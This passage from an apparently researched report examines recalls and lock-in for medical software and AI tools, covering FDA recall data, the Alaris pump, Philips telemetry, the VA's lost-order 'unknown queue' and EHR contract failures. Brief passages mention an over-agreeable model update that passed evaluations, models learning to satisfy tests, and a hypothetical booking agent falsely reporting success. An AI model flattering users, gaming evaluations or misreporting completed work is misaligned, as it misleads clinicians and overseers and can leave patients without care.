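A ratio of 1 means no difference, and only the first interval is clearly above 1. The last row shows the paper's main finding, that devices with missing clinical evidence were more likely to be recalled. Ren and colleagues counted this as a finding because they accepted any association with at least an 80% probability of being real, a low threshold. For a typical device with no safety reports, they put the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study (1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%), and these ranges overlap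 almost entirely.

Taken together, the studies make it likely that untested devices have more recalls, but they don't establish how many more. HealthDay (2026) reports a later analysis in which only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, so most of the clinical studies that counted as testing in the figures above presumably measured whether a device was accurate, not whether patients did better with it.

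### Why a low recall rate proves little

Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in either the FDA's database of adverse events or the European safety notices. A hospital that watched both sources would have had no warning for about half of the recalls.

Many faults never lead to a recall at all. Somebody has to notice the fault, and the company has to treat the repair as a recall. The share of devices recalled is therefore roughly

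*R* = *f* × *n* × *c*

where *f* is the share of devices with a serious fault, *n* is the chance that somebody notices it, and *c* is the chance that the company then declares a recall. With invented numbers, if 10% of devices have a serious fault, people notice 60% of the faults and companies declare 80% of those, the recall rate is 4.8%. If 40% have a serious fault, people notice only 20% and companies declare 60%, it is also 4.8%. The observed rate can't distinguish a fairly safe market from a badly monitored one. For about seven years, QRISK2 would have appeared in such a study as a product with no recalls.

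This matters most for software sold without hardware, which had a recall rate of only 2.1%. It may have fewer ways to fail, since it has no battery or casing. But a vendor can also change software on its own servers and describe the change as an update. The FDA doesn't require a report on a change that improves a device without reducing a risk to health, and the company first judges which kind of change it has made. Lee and colleagues left out updates that companies had not labelled as recalls.

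### A pump that hospitals could not give up

The BD Alaris infusion pump shows how little a recall can do when most hospitals depend on one supplier. The pump delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's vein at a controlled rate. It runs on software and connects to hospitals' record systems, though it isn't AI. After a string of hardware and software recalls, including a Class I recall in 2020 reported by FDAnews, the FDA required the manufacturer, BD, to submit a new application for its changes to the pump. BD stopped distributing new pumps except in cases of medical necessity, according to MedTech Dive.

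Hospitals kept using their Alaris pumps. BD said at the time that Alaris was involved in the care of 70% of patients on infusion pumps, and one analyst put its share of the US market at 55% to 60%. On those figures, replacing every Alaris pump during the pandemic would have required rivals to supply more pumps than they already had in use, and hospitals to retrain their nurses and rebuild the pumps' links to their records.

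The FDA cleared an updated Alaris infusion pump on July 21, 2023. In its announcement, BD (2023) said that a majority of US hospitals used Alaris and that it would repair or replace every pump on the US market. BD told customers in a letter the same day that the FDA also expected it to do this, and that the work would take place "over the coming years". Some hospitals must therefore have used unrepaired pumps for well over three years after the 2020 recall. Healio's *FDA clears updated Alaris infusion pump; recall remediation remains ‘top priority’* (2023) also describes older devices as still in use at the time of the clearance.

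BD's market position suffered surprisingly little from three years without normal sales. The analyst thought its market share had held steady for several years and expected pent-up demand for the new version. In its announcement, BD claimed the largest number of nurses trained on its pumps and the largest number of customers with pumps linked to their records. Both would count as switching costs in Farrell and Klemperer's sense.

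BD began another recall in July 2025, after the new clearance, because the pump might deliver fluid outside its stated accuracy when used with certain tubing sets (FDA, *Class 1 Device Recall BD Alaris Pump Module Model 8100*, 2025). The recall covers pump modules of every serial number, apparently including those BD had already repaired. BD sent four notices between July and September, then an updated one in December in which it told hospitals to discard the listed tubing. The FDA still lists the recall as open.

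Hospitals probably had reasons besides BD's market dominance to keep the old pumps. A pump with a known fault, used carefully, may be safer than an unfamiliar one, so some hospitals might have kept theirs even if they had many alternatives. The FDA could stop new sales, which put pressure on BD, but because BD dominated the market, an order to stop using the pumps would have left many patients without infusions. The FDA would be in much the same position if it found a serious fault in an AI tool that most hospitals relied on and those hospitals had not maintained their fallback.

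### A recall with one copy of the software

Philips had to correct only one copy of its software in a recall that began in late 2024. The company runs a service for patients who wear a heart monitor at home. Its software analyses the recordings and sends suspicious events to technicians, who decide whether to alert the patient's doctor. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* reports that between July 2022 and July 2024 some events never reached a technician, including dangerous heart rhythms that met the criteria for alerting the doctor. The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two deaths connected with the fault, and classified the recall as Class I.

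The cause was a disabled analysis step, which FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) attributes to "use error." The record lists the affected software as versions 6.5 to 7.4, so the mistake seems to have persisted through several upgrades. It gives the scale as about 130,000, presumably patients or prescriptions, across 41,282 customers, all served by a single copy of the software. By January 2025, Philips (2025) reported that the service was working normally and that the recall involved no returned devices and no update to the monitors' software.

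The repair was therefore very easy, but tracing the patients was not. The faulty period ended in July 2024, and Philips's letter to doctors is dated December 18 in the FDA's record, around five months later. MedTech Dive gives November 20 as the start of the recall. Doctors had to log in to a website, look through a list of their patients and choose whose recordings Philips should analyse again. Philips did not contact patients, so they would hear nothing if their doctor's office ignored the letter. Philips also told doctors that it would put any newly found emergencies in a summary report instead of alerting them in the usual way.

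The FDA still lists this recall as open too, even though nobody is using the faulty setting. This is another reason for caution about the 59% figure, because an open recall may mean that old pumps are still at the bedside or that some doctors have not read a list of patients. Philips could offer the new analysis only because it had kept two years of heart recordings.

As with QRISK2, a single central error affected every customer. Doctors had no way to see the error, because a cardiologist who receives no alert about a patient reasonably assumes there was nothing to report.

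### Software that device law does not reach

All of these powers apply only to devices. In 2016 Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information about the patient or with sources such as guidelines. It must support or advise a health professional, who makes the decision. The professional must be able to check the basis of the recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

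The FDA revised its reading of these criteria in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. Its examples put common hospital tools in quite different positions:

| Tool | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Software that highlights abnormalities in a scan | Device |
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke, based on the patient's record | Device |
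| Score for future heart disease, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| The same score for the next 24 hours | Device |
| List of treatment options whose basis the doctor can check | Not a device |
| Software that helps to assemble discharge papers | Not a device |

FDA guidance treats a sepsis alarm as a device because it gives a specific answer and staff have too little time to check how the alarm reached it. Under this interpretation, the FDA could oversee the sepsis alerts that EHR vendors supply and order a recall if one were dangerous enough. But the guidance is not binding and names no products, so it's unclear what the agency would do about any particular vendor's alert.

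In 2022 the FDA said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease was a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the new version of the guidance drops this statement but does not quite reverse it. Such a score may still legally be a device, but the FDA says it will not enforce the rules where only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An American version of QRISK2, which predicts the ten-year risk of heart disease from ordinary details in the patient's record, would probably benefit from this policy. If its vendor mistranslated the diagnosis codes, the FDA would have to change its position on enforcement before it could act as the MHRA did.

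Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, think the FDA was often too strict with low-risk software. But they warn that risk scores nobody has properly validated can endanger patients, and they find it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. Under the new policy, doctors get useful calculators sooner and small companies avoid an expensive application. Most heart-risk scores are unlikely to harm anyone quickly, and the policy's drawback appears only when a score is wrong and the vendor is slow to admit it.

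The regulatory status of note-writing tools is less certain. The FDA's guidance gives no example of software that drafts a note from a conversation. A tool that only drafts notes arguably recommends nothing, so its vendor has little reason to apply for clearance. If it also suggested a diagnosis, it might need clearance. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* finds the status of general-purpose medical chatbots similarly unclear, because a user can ask the same chatbot for a reading list and then for a diagnosis.

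When a tool falls outside device law, its vendor has no duty under that law to report a correction, warn customers or check that they acted. The hospital has to rely on its contract and the vendor's cooperation, and after HTI-5 it may not have a model card either. Device law probably wouldn't cover misalignment in a note-writer. Even when the tool is a device, the FDA's recall rules apply to its manufacturer. If the fault came from a general-purpose model, the FDA could require the tool's vendor to stop using that model, but would have more difficulty making OpenAI or Anthropic retrain it.

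### Change plans approved in advance

The FDA has tried to speed up corrections to tools that count as devices. BD waited two years for clearance of its updated pump. A machine-learning model may need retraining every few months, so requiring a new application for each significant change could leave hospitals with an outdated version most of the time.

The FDA lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for an AI device. Knobbe Martens, a law firm, describes the plan as a document that sets out which changes the company will make to the device and how it will assess them. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the company can then make those changes without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need one. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in August 2025.

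Take a hypothetical plan for a sepsis alert. The vendor might promise to retrain the model on new patients every six months, test each version on 20,000 hospital stays that it has kept aside, and release it only if it finds at least 60% of sepsis cases with no more false alarms than before. How much this helps depends on the fault:

| Fault | Would the plan help? |
|---|---|
| Coding error | A little, since a simple repair may not need a new application anyway |
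| Dataset shift | A great deal, if the test includes recent patients from several hospitals |
| Unfair or wrong design | Probably not, because a new prediction target would fall outside the plan |
| Misalignment | Only if the test measures something the model has not learned to satisfy |

The last row describes a serious weakness. OpenAI's over-agreeable update passed its evaluations and pleased the people who tried it. A change plan with similar tests would have allowed a company to release such a model without departing from its approved procedure.

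Faster updates can also introduce faults. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) traced half of AI device recalls to the design of the device or its software, and found that software changes also contributed substantially. Under such a plan, a hospital could receive several versions a year that the FDA has not reviewed individually.

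### Corrective powers in the European Union and the United Kingdom

A repair on site counts as a recall in the United States, but under the EU's Medical Device Regulation a recall means getting the product back from its users, and a repair is one kind of corrective action. A manufacturer whose device breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, and national authorities can order this if the company does too little. The manufacturer must also send customers a field safety notice when it takes corrective action over a safety risk. Ren and colleagues found 179 separate notices from 18 European countries, concerning 39 of their 903 devices.

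Unlike American law, the EU regulation has no exemption for software whose advice a doctor can check. Software that a company intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is generally a device, so a heart-risk calculator that the FDA chooses not to regulate would normally fall under the European rules.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the organisations using it. The option to disable is a useful addition because TPP did this to QRISK2 and vendors can do it to most hosted AI. Under Article 26, a hospital that has reason to believe a high-risk system endangers patients' health must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use.

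That duty could conflict with patients' interests. In the earlier sepsis example, when nobody had time to score patients by hand, switching off a faulty alert did more harm than keeping it on. A sensible hospital would have a working fallback before the duty applies, and it now has longer to prepare one. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date generally applies to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, hospitals in the EU have to rely mainly on device law to get a faulty tool corrected.

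In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Medical Devices Act 2021 lets the MHRA order a company to stop supplying a device or to take specific safety measures, and organise a recall itself if necessary. Britain may also treat note-writing tools more strictly than the United States. Under NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, a product that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. If so, the MHRA could order its vendor to act on a fault that might not fall under any device regulator in an American hospital.

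## Replacing the whole record system

A hospital sometimes can't switch off the unsafe part of its record system without losing something it needs, such as prescribing. If the vendor won't or can't repair the fault, and no regulator can force a repair, the hospital has to keep using the faulty system or replace the whole thing.

A single AI tool would rarely justify replacing the whole record system. The invented hospital admits about 18,250 patients a year. With the faulty sepsis alert off and nurses scoring by hand, there were 15 late treatments per 1,000 admissions, against 10 with a working alert. A new record system with a working alert would therefore prevent about 91 late treatments a year. Suppose it takes two years to install, and mistakes around go-live do as much harm as 200 late treatments. The new system would have prevented more harm than it caused only a little over four years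 after installation began. If the hospital had no way to switch the old alert off, the harm in the meantime would be 19 per 1,000 admissions, and the new system would reach that point after a little over three years.

Replacing the whole system makes more sense when the fault is in a function as basic as delivering doctors' orders. The known cases involve such faults in ordinary record software, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

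### What a migration involves

The work starts with mapping the data, which means matching each field and code in the old system to one in the new system. Somebody also has to decide what to leave behind. A mistake in an old blood result does harm only if a doctor relies on it. Open orders, future appointments and repeat prescriptions are riskier because somebody still has to act on them. If one goes missing, the new record may contain no sign that it ever existed.

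| Work | What it includes | Effect on AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Data conversion | Mapping fields and codes; moving or retyping open orders | A model may read an empty or altered field, and its scores shift |
| Interfaces | Connecting laboratories, scanners, pharmacies and other hospitals | Each third-party tool needs a new connection |
| Retraining | Teaching every user; extra staff at go-live | Staff meet new alerts while they are still learning the screens |
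| Running two systems | Keeping the old one for sites or records that have not moved | Two versions of a tool, with separate logs |
| Building work | Power, cooling, cabling, equipment rooms | Little |

A hospital that replaces its EHR usually loses the old vendor's tools. If it leaves Epic, for example, it loses Epic's sepsis model and has to choose another. Third-party tools can move to the new system, but that system may record the same data differently, for instance by storing temperature every hour instead of every four. This is a form of dataset shift, so a hospital that migrates to get rid of one faulty model has to repeat local validation for every model it keeps.

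Replacing a record system can require building work, which is easy to overlook. *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) reports that the VA, which is moving its hospitals to Oracle's record system, expected about $400 million in additional construction through the 2026 fiscal year. Hospitals needed better wiring, air conditioning and data cabling, and space for the hardware. The VA also has to run two record systems until the last hospital moves, which it expects in 2031, eleven years after the first.

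### Orders that went nowhere

The VA built its old record system, VistA, itself. In 2018 the department signed a $10 billion contract to replace VistA with a system from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The replacement was the VA's fourth attempt in two decades to modernise its records, according to Will. A hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first site to use the new system on October 24, 2020.

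*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the VA's inspector general, describes how the new system failed to deliver some doctors' orders. A doctor who ordered an X-ray or a follow-up appointment had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The list showed every location at the hospital, including those that Cerner had not matched to that kind of order. If the doctor picked an unmatched location, the system accepted the order as successful but sent it to a holding list called the "unknown queue". The clinic or laboratory never received the order, and hospital staff could not see the queue. VistA would have warned the doctor and prevented them from signing the order.

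Four days after the new system went live, a radiology technician reported missing orders because patients were asking about scans that nobody had booked. The next day Cerner's support desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. These were outstanding radiology orders that staff had retyped from the old system during the migration. By the end of June 2021, the new system had failed to deliver 8,531 radiology orders and 2,512 others.

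VA clinicians made 1,286 assessments and found 149 cases of harm. They classed two as major, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. In one of the major cases, a psychiatric follow-up order for a homeless patient at risk of suicide went into the queue, and nobody booked the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line while holding a razor and planning to die, and was hospitalized. In one of the minor cases, a patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment with a pharmacist.

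About a third of the 149 cases had consequences more serious than minor harm, which the VA defines as involving no injury and no extra care. The VA's deputy secretary objected to counting radiology orders among the 11,000, saying they were not really unfilled because radiology staff with the right access could find them in a "virtual room" in the system. The inspector general kept them in the count because staff still had to deal with each one. The inspectors did not check the VA's data for accuracy or completeness, so the reviewers may have missed some cases.

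### How long the repair took

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2020 | Technician reports missing orders |
| June 2021 | A VA leader identifies removing unmatched locations as a way to cut the risk; the VA begins reviewing patients for harm |
| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing those locations |
| February 2022 | Cerner adds a warning for doctors |
| March 2022 | VA staff can list the orders in the queue themselves |
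| June 23, 2022 | Inspectors find 522 orders in the queue |

Until March 2022, a Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily list of lost orders, and staff then cancelled and re-entered each one. On June 23, the head of the VA's record programme told the inspectors that the repair work was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 orders in it that morning.

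More than 15 months passed between the first report and the warning on the doctor's screen. TPP had QRISK2 repaired 44 days after the British regulator heard of the fault, though TPP had identified errors earlier that month. Shortening a list and adding a warning don't look technically difficult, so the delay at the VA probably had more to do with priorities, or with how the VA and Cerner approved changes. By May 2022, two more VA hospitals had started using the system.

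Switching the queue off would not have helped. According to the deputy secretary, leaders of the VA's hospitals in the Pacific Northwest firmly opposed eliminating it, presumably because it at least showed them which orders had failed. The inspector general called this a false choice, since Cerner could have improved the delivery of orders while keeping the queue. Still, the case shows how a fault can be inseparable from something staff need, because orders got lost in the queue but staff also relied on the list of its contents to find and re-enter them.

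### What Cerner knew

Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the unknown queue on the company's help forum since at least 2014, and one Cerner leader told the inspectors that every client had the queue. The inspectors found no evidence that Cerner gave the VA usable information about it before the system went live. A Cerner vice president, whom the company's lawyers had named as its expert on the subject, did not know of any such notice.

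Cerner later produced documentation indicating that a VA leader had approved using the queue in January 2020. That leader and the leader's supervisor both told the inspectors that they had not heard of the queue before go-live, and the VA could not find the email said to record the approval. The deputy secretary nevertheless defended Cerner, responding that the VA and Cerner had developed the queue together and that orders went unfilled mainly because of human error, such as data entry mistakes. The inspector general rejected both points. A doctor who chose a location that the system offered, and saw the order go through, made at most a minor error.

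The inspector general also asked the VA to find out why Cerner had failed to mention the queue, but closed that recommendation in September 2022 as not implemented. A less familiar problem with dependence is that the customer isn't a very good check on its supplier. Managers who have committed a hospital system to one vendor for many years have a reason to see a fault as a training problem, because any other explanation calls their own decision into question. It is impossible to prove whether that happened here.

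### The pause and the second rollout

The VA paused the rollout in April 2023 because of users' concerns, when five sites were live. A sixth, which it shares with the military, went live in March 2024. The first five hospitals kept using the system during the pause, and the major incidents that auditors counted up to March 2024 happened there. The pause protected patients at hospitals that had not yet switched, but patients at the first five had to wait for the repairs.

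MeriTalk quotes GAO, Congress's auditor, as saying that the VA "made numerous system improvements during the pause, but more can be done". The rollout resumed in 2026. The latest account, GAO's November 18 testimony to the Senate, *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, reports that the VA brought 13 medical centres onto the system in six months, compared with six in the three and a half years to March 2024, and plans to add another 26 in 2027. EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) adds that the 2026 sites brought the system to more than 780,000 veterans and 42,000 staff, and that the VA aims to have all 170 medical centres on it by November 2031.

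Standardisation seems to account for much of the speed. *Here's how Congress, stakeholders are preparing for Oracle execs to testify* (Will, 2026) reports that VA secretary Doug Collins attributed it to the decision to make about 90% of the product the same at every site. The early sites had customised it heavily. A standard version is easier to install and repair, but any fault in it will be present at every site.

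It is too early to say whether the system is now safe. VA officials told GAO that the first four sites of 2026, all in Michigan, were generally meeting their performance targets, and that this suggested the hospitals could serve veterans about as well as before. GAO had not assessed whether the measures were valid or the data reliable, according to EconoTimes, and the VA had not finished its survey of users.

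Collins said in mid-November that the two newest sites, in Anchorage and Cleveland, "had no problems at all". Both had been live for less than three months. At Spokane, the VA did not begin to review patients for harm from lost orders until about eight months after go-live, so the lack of reported problems this early is weak evidence of safety. It is still some evidence, because staff at Spokane had noticed missing orders within days.

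The association of VA physicians and dentists is less confident. *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system* (Graham, 2026) reports that it wants the VA to stop adding sites until independent reviewers have checked patient safety and the problems at hospitals already using the system are fixed. In *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026), a former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off for warning that poor training and unresolved clinical problems could endanger veterans. This is one person's allegation, but it concerns the same kind of knowledge that the VA lacked in 2020.

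GAO has made 18 recommendations on the programme since 2020, and by November the VA had not fully carried out 11 of them. GAO testimony given in September under the same title (Harris, 2026) put the number at 14 as of August, so there has been some recent progress. One remaining gap is that the programme has no complete schedule of the required work, so the VA and Congress can't easily see what else will slip if a repair takes longer than planned.

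### Lock-in or a fault worth fixing?

Asked about the programme's future, Collins said, "I don't have an option. This is what we use now." His answer closely matches the definition of lock-in, but by the end of 2026 only 19 of the VA's 170 medical centres will be using Oracle's system, and the rest will still be on the old one. Only five were using Oracle's system when the VA paused in 2023. Most of the cost of leaving was still to come, and the VA could have avoided much of it by not expanding the system further.

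The VA had respectable reasons to stay with Oracle. A vendor could repair most of the faults that inspectors had described, and GAO agrees that many things improved. Returning to VistA would have meant relying on a system that the VA's deputy secretary calls antiquated and that the department had already tried and failed to modernise three times. The military uses the same Oracle product, so a shared system spares veterans a gap in their records when they move to VA care. A different vendor would have needed years to catch up, and few companies could have taken on the job.

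On this evidence, the 2023 decision looks more like a judgement that the faults could be fixed than a simple result of lock-in. The decision becomes harder to reverse with each wave of deployment, because each new medical centre adds staff who no longer use VistA and patients whose recent history is in Oracle's database. If the VA keeps to its plan, 45 medical centres, or 26%, will be on the system at the end of 2027.

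The money should help to settle the question, but the figures keep moving:

| Figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Contract cap, 2018 | $10 billion | Most the VA could pay the vendor |
| Life-cycle estimate, 2022 | $49.8 billion | Installing and running the system |
| VA estimate, September 2025 | $37.2 billion | Rollout to 2031, without about $11 billion for upkeep |
| Contract cap, August 2026 | $27 billion | Most the VA can pay Oracle |
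| VA estimate, November 2026 | $56.5 billion | Total |

The 2022 figure comes from *Most GAO recommendations for VA EHR program remain unfulfilled* (Becker's Hospital Review), which also reports that the VA had committed $13.84 billion by early 2025. The newest total comes from *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B. Auditors still can't verify* (Oliverio, 2026). Auditors are still waiting for the records behind that total.

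The higher cap resembles Farrell and Klemperer's "bargain-then-ripoff", but Oracle's chief executive, Mike Sicilia, told lawmakers that the scope of the work had grown, according to Hughes (2026), in *Lawmakers press Oracle CEO on ballooning VA EHR modernization costs*. The cap is also only the most the VA can spend, and a faster rollout reaches it sooner. However, the VA's contracting documents also list "unanticipated complexities" and heavy customisation at individual sites as causes. In 2022 Sicilia had told the Senate that Oracle would absorb the costs of any "performance or workflow" problems above the original $10 billion. The public figures do not make clear how much of the extra $17 billion that promise covers.

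Nobody outside the VA can weigh the gain from switching against its full cost while auditors can't reproduce the estimated cost of staying. It is more practical to ask whether any result would make the VA stop. The VA paused once, in 2023, and it could have set out in advance what would bring another pause, such as a certain number of lost orders or serious incidents at the 13 new sites. If the secretary now means literally that there is no option, the VA is locked in, even if it was right to judge that the faults were fixable.

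### A return to the old system after three days

Västra Götaland, the Swedish region around Gothenburg, instead went back to its old systems. In November 2024 it started using Millennium, the Oracle product on which the VA's system is also based, at its first sites around the town of Borås. Staff soon reported risks to patients, and the region stopped using it after three days.

This was possible because the old systems still worked. Most of the region had not switched yet, so it was still maintaining them, and staff at the first sites had been using them the week before. There was also little to carry back. Migration teams usually build the data conversion in one direction only, so staff may have to copy new notes, orders and prescriptions into the old record by hand. At the invented hospital, with 50 admissions a day and half an hour of copying for each, the work grows like this:

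| Time since go-live | Admissions to copy back | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 150 | 75 |
| 90 days | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| 1 year | 18,250 | 9,125 |

After three days, a dozen people can do it in one long shift. After a year, it would take five or six people another full year, and until they finished, the old record would be missing much of what doctors needed.

A quick return to the old system works only for faults that people notice quickly. In Spokane, the technician's report came on the fourth day, by which time Västra Götaland had stopped, and the full extent of the lost orders took months to emerge. A hospital that wants the option of reversing a migration therefore has to keep the old system ready for longer than three days, even though a second live system costs money and staff may look in the wrong one. It can shorten this period by looking for hidden faults from the first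 day. Spokane could have found its lost orders on the first evening by comparing the number doctors signed with the number each department received.

Västra Götaland's decision also carried risks, because staff had to change systems twice in a week and each change can lead to mistakes. Nobody can know how patients would have fared if the region had carried on and repaired the faults. The VA did carry on and make repairs, and one fault at its first hospital led to at least 149 cases of harm.

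### Do patients usually come to harm?

Many hospitals have replaced their record systems without a scandal. The best-known study of such replacements is Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena's *Adverse inpatient outcomes during the transition to a new electronic health record system* (BMJ, 2016). It covered 17 US hospitals with a verifiable go-live date in 2011 or 2012, and compared Medicare patients admitted in the 90 days before that date with those admitted in the 90 days after. The controls were 399 hospitals in the same areas over the same periods.

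| At the 17 hospitals | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare admissions | 28,235 | 26,453 |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | 6.74% | 7.15% |
| Readmissions within 30 days of discharge | 19.9% | 19.0% |
| Safety events per 1,000 admissions | 10.5 | 11.4 |

None of the three outcomes changed significantly after the researchers adjusted for the trend at the control hospitals. This is fairly good evidence that changing the record system doesn't normally cause a disaster on the wards.

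The study is weaker evidence that replacing the record system is harmless. Before comparison with the controls, the death rate rose by 0.41 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost no change to a rise of about 0.8 points, or eight more deaths per 1,000 admissions. An average over 17 hospitals can also hide one that did badly. The hospitals averaged about 1,600 admissions each per period, so a typical hospital's death rate would have had to rise from 6.7% to about 9% for its own figures to show the increase reliably.

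Han and colleagues reported in the journal Pediatrics in 2005 that the death rate among children transferred to a Pittsburgh hospital rose from 2.8% to 6.6% after it introduced computerised ordering. Staff could not enter orders until a child had arrived and been registered, which delayed treatment. A children's hospital in Seattle later introduced computerised ordering and found no rise in deaths in its intensive-care unit. Both studies compared one hospital with its own past, so other changes may have affected the results, but the difference suggests that preparation matters at least as much as the software.

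The BMJ study would also have missed nearly everything that went wrong in Spokane. Most of the lost orders were for X-rays, clinic visits and similar care, and the harm came from waiting, in one case for 14 months. Counts of deaths and readmissions within 30 days don't include a patient who waits that long for diabetes care. To find such harm, a study would have to follow outpatients for a year or more and count the orders that nobody carried out.

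### What carries over to AI

An AI agent that books referrals could create a problem much like the unknown queue if it reported success after sending requests somewhere nobody reads. The doctor would see the same false confirmation as the doctors in Spokane. Comparing the number of referrals requested with the number received each day would catch both faults, without anyone needing to know how the agent works.

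Such functions can also be as hard to separate from the rest of the record system as the queue was. A hospital can hide a sepsis score in minutes, but if AI agents from its EHR vendor handle scheduling, ordering and messages, switching them off may stop all three. Replacing them with another company's agents could require changes throughout the record system, or a new record system.

AI vendors will probably have an even greater advantage in information. Any Cerner customer who thought to search the help forum could have read about the unknown queue years before the VA went live. A hospital that buys an AI tool can ask other customers about faults they have seen, but those customers can't tell the hospital how the developer trained the model. If the model is misaligned, they may not have noticed.

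The old way of working can disappear faster with AI than with record software. VistA will still be running at most VA hospitals in 2027, but a model provider can retire an old model whenever it chooses, and nurses can lose the habit of scoring by hand within a few years. A hospital that replaces an AI tool has the same reason as Västra Götaland to keep the previous one ready to run, and should ask the vendor how long it can do so.

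AI is in one respect much easier to replace than a record system, because the patient's data stay in the record when a hospital changes models, and nobody has to convert or copy them. The hospital can also run the old and new models silently on the same patients and compare their output before any doctor sees it. Nobody can test a record system that way, because doctors would have to enter every order twice. If the new model turns out to be worse, the hospital can go back to the old one after three months almost as easily as after three days. The hospital can do all this only if the model is separate from the record system and it has permission to connect another, which depends largely on the contracts it signed when it bought them.

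## Contract terms and procurement that make leaving possible

A hospital has most of its bargaining power over a vendor before it signs the contract. In 2003 the English health service was in about as strong a position as a customer can have, because it was buying record systems for almost the whole country. The health service still paid one supplier more in a single year after dismissing it than in the four years before.

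### A supplier that England dismissed and kept paying

The National Programme for IT, launched in 2002, aimed to give every NHS patient in England an electronic record. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) reports that the Department of Health signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion, with four companies. Each company was the only supplier for one or two regions. Fujitsu had the South, where it was to install Millennium, the Cerner product that Västra Götaland later gave up after three days.

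Fujitsu ran into difficulties, and in 2007 it began ten months of talks with the Department about new terms. They disagreed about who should pay for changes to the software. Fujitsu called the changes new requirements, while the Department said most were repairs needed to make the system fit for purpose. The Department ended Fujitsu's contract in May 2008. A hospital could have the same dispute with an AI vendor if their contract doesn't say whether retraining a model counts as maintenance.

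Eight hospital trusts were already using Millennium, and the Department judged that taking it away would put patients at risk. Fujitsu therefore kept running the system, and its charges doubled because the old contract terms no longer applied. BT agreed to take over but didn't finish moving the data and services until March 2010, 22 months after the termination. The move cost about £10.5 million per trust, even though only the company running the software changed.

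| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments to Fujitsu up to termination | £71 million |
| Payments to Fujitsu in the year before BT took over | £80 million |
| BT's price for moving seven trusts | £74 million |
| Department's legal costs by 2013 | £31.5 million |
| Payment to Fujitsu during the dispute | £65 million |
| Further settlement, as reported in 2018 | about £400 million |

The legal costs come from UK Parliament's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013), and the £65 million comes from HSJ's *Revealed*. The last figure is less certain because Digital Health's *Department close to settling 10-year NPfIT legal battle with Fujitsu* (2018) describes it as the sum people were mentioning, and neither side would comment.

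According to Digital Health, the programme's leaders boasted that their contracts were extremely tight and that they paid only for systems that worked. Payment on delivery protected the public from paying for systems that never arrived, since Fujitsu had received only £71 million of a £1.1 billion contract. But it did not limit the price of running the live systems once the contract had ended.

The Department was in an even weaker position with CSC, which took over Accenture's regions in 2007 and so held most of the country. The Public Accounts Committee warned that relying on the two remaining suppliers reduced the Department's leverage (UK Parliament, 2009). In late 2009 CSC's new record system had 3,128 known defects, against a contractual limit of 700. The Department nevertheless conceded that ending the contract might cost more than completing it (UK Parliament, *MPs report on the National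 Programme for IT in the NHS*, 2011). It had promised CSC 160 trusts as customers and couldn't supply them, so it was in breach too. Computer Weekly's *NPfIT legacy* adds that later payments to CSC were partly meant to avoid another legal dispute like the one with Fujitsu.

The government began to dismantle the programme in 2011. Contracts were only part of the problem, because the programme also lacked support from clinicians. Some of its national services still work well. A hospital buying a sepsis alert is making a far smaller purchase than a record system for southern England, but it can make the same mistakes if it promises a minimum volume or leaves the price of the contract's last months unsettled.

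### A break clause with no successor ready

NHS England has since signed a contract that is easier to leave, at least on paper. The Federated Data Platform links data held in different hospital systems so staff can, for example, match waiting patients to free operating theatres. The platform isn't clinical AI, but hospitals build their working routines on it in much the same way. A group led by the American company Palantir won the contract in 2023, and it is worth up to £330 million over seven years. Powell (2026) explains in *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that NHS England committed only to the first three years, to March 2027, with options to extend. People call this the break clause, though strictly it is a right not to renew.

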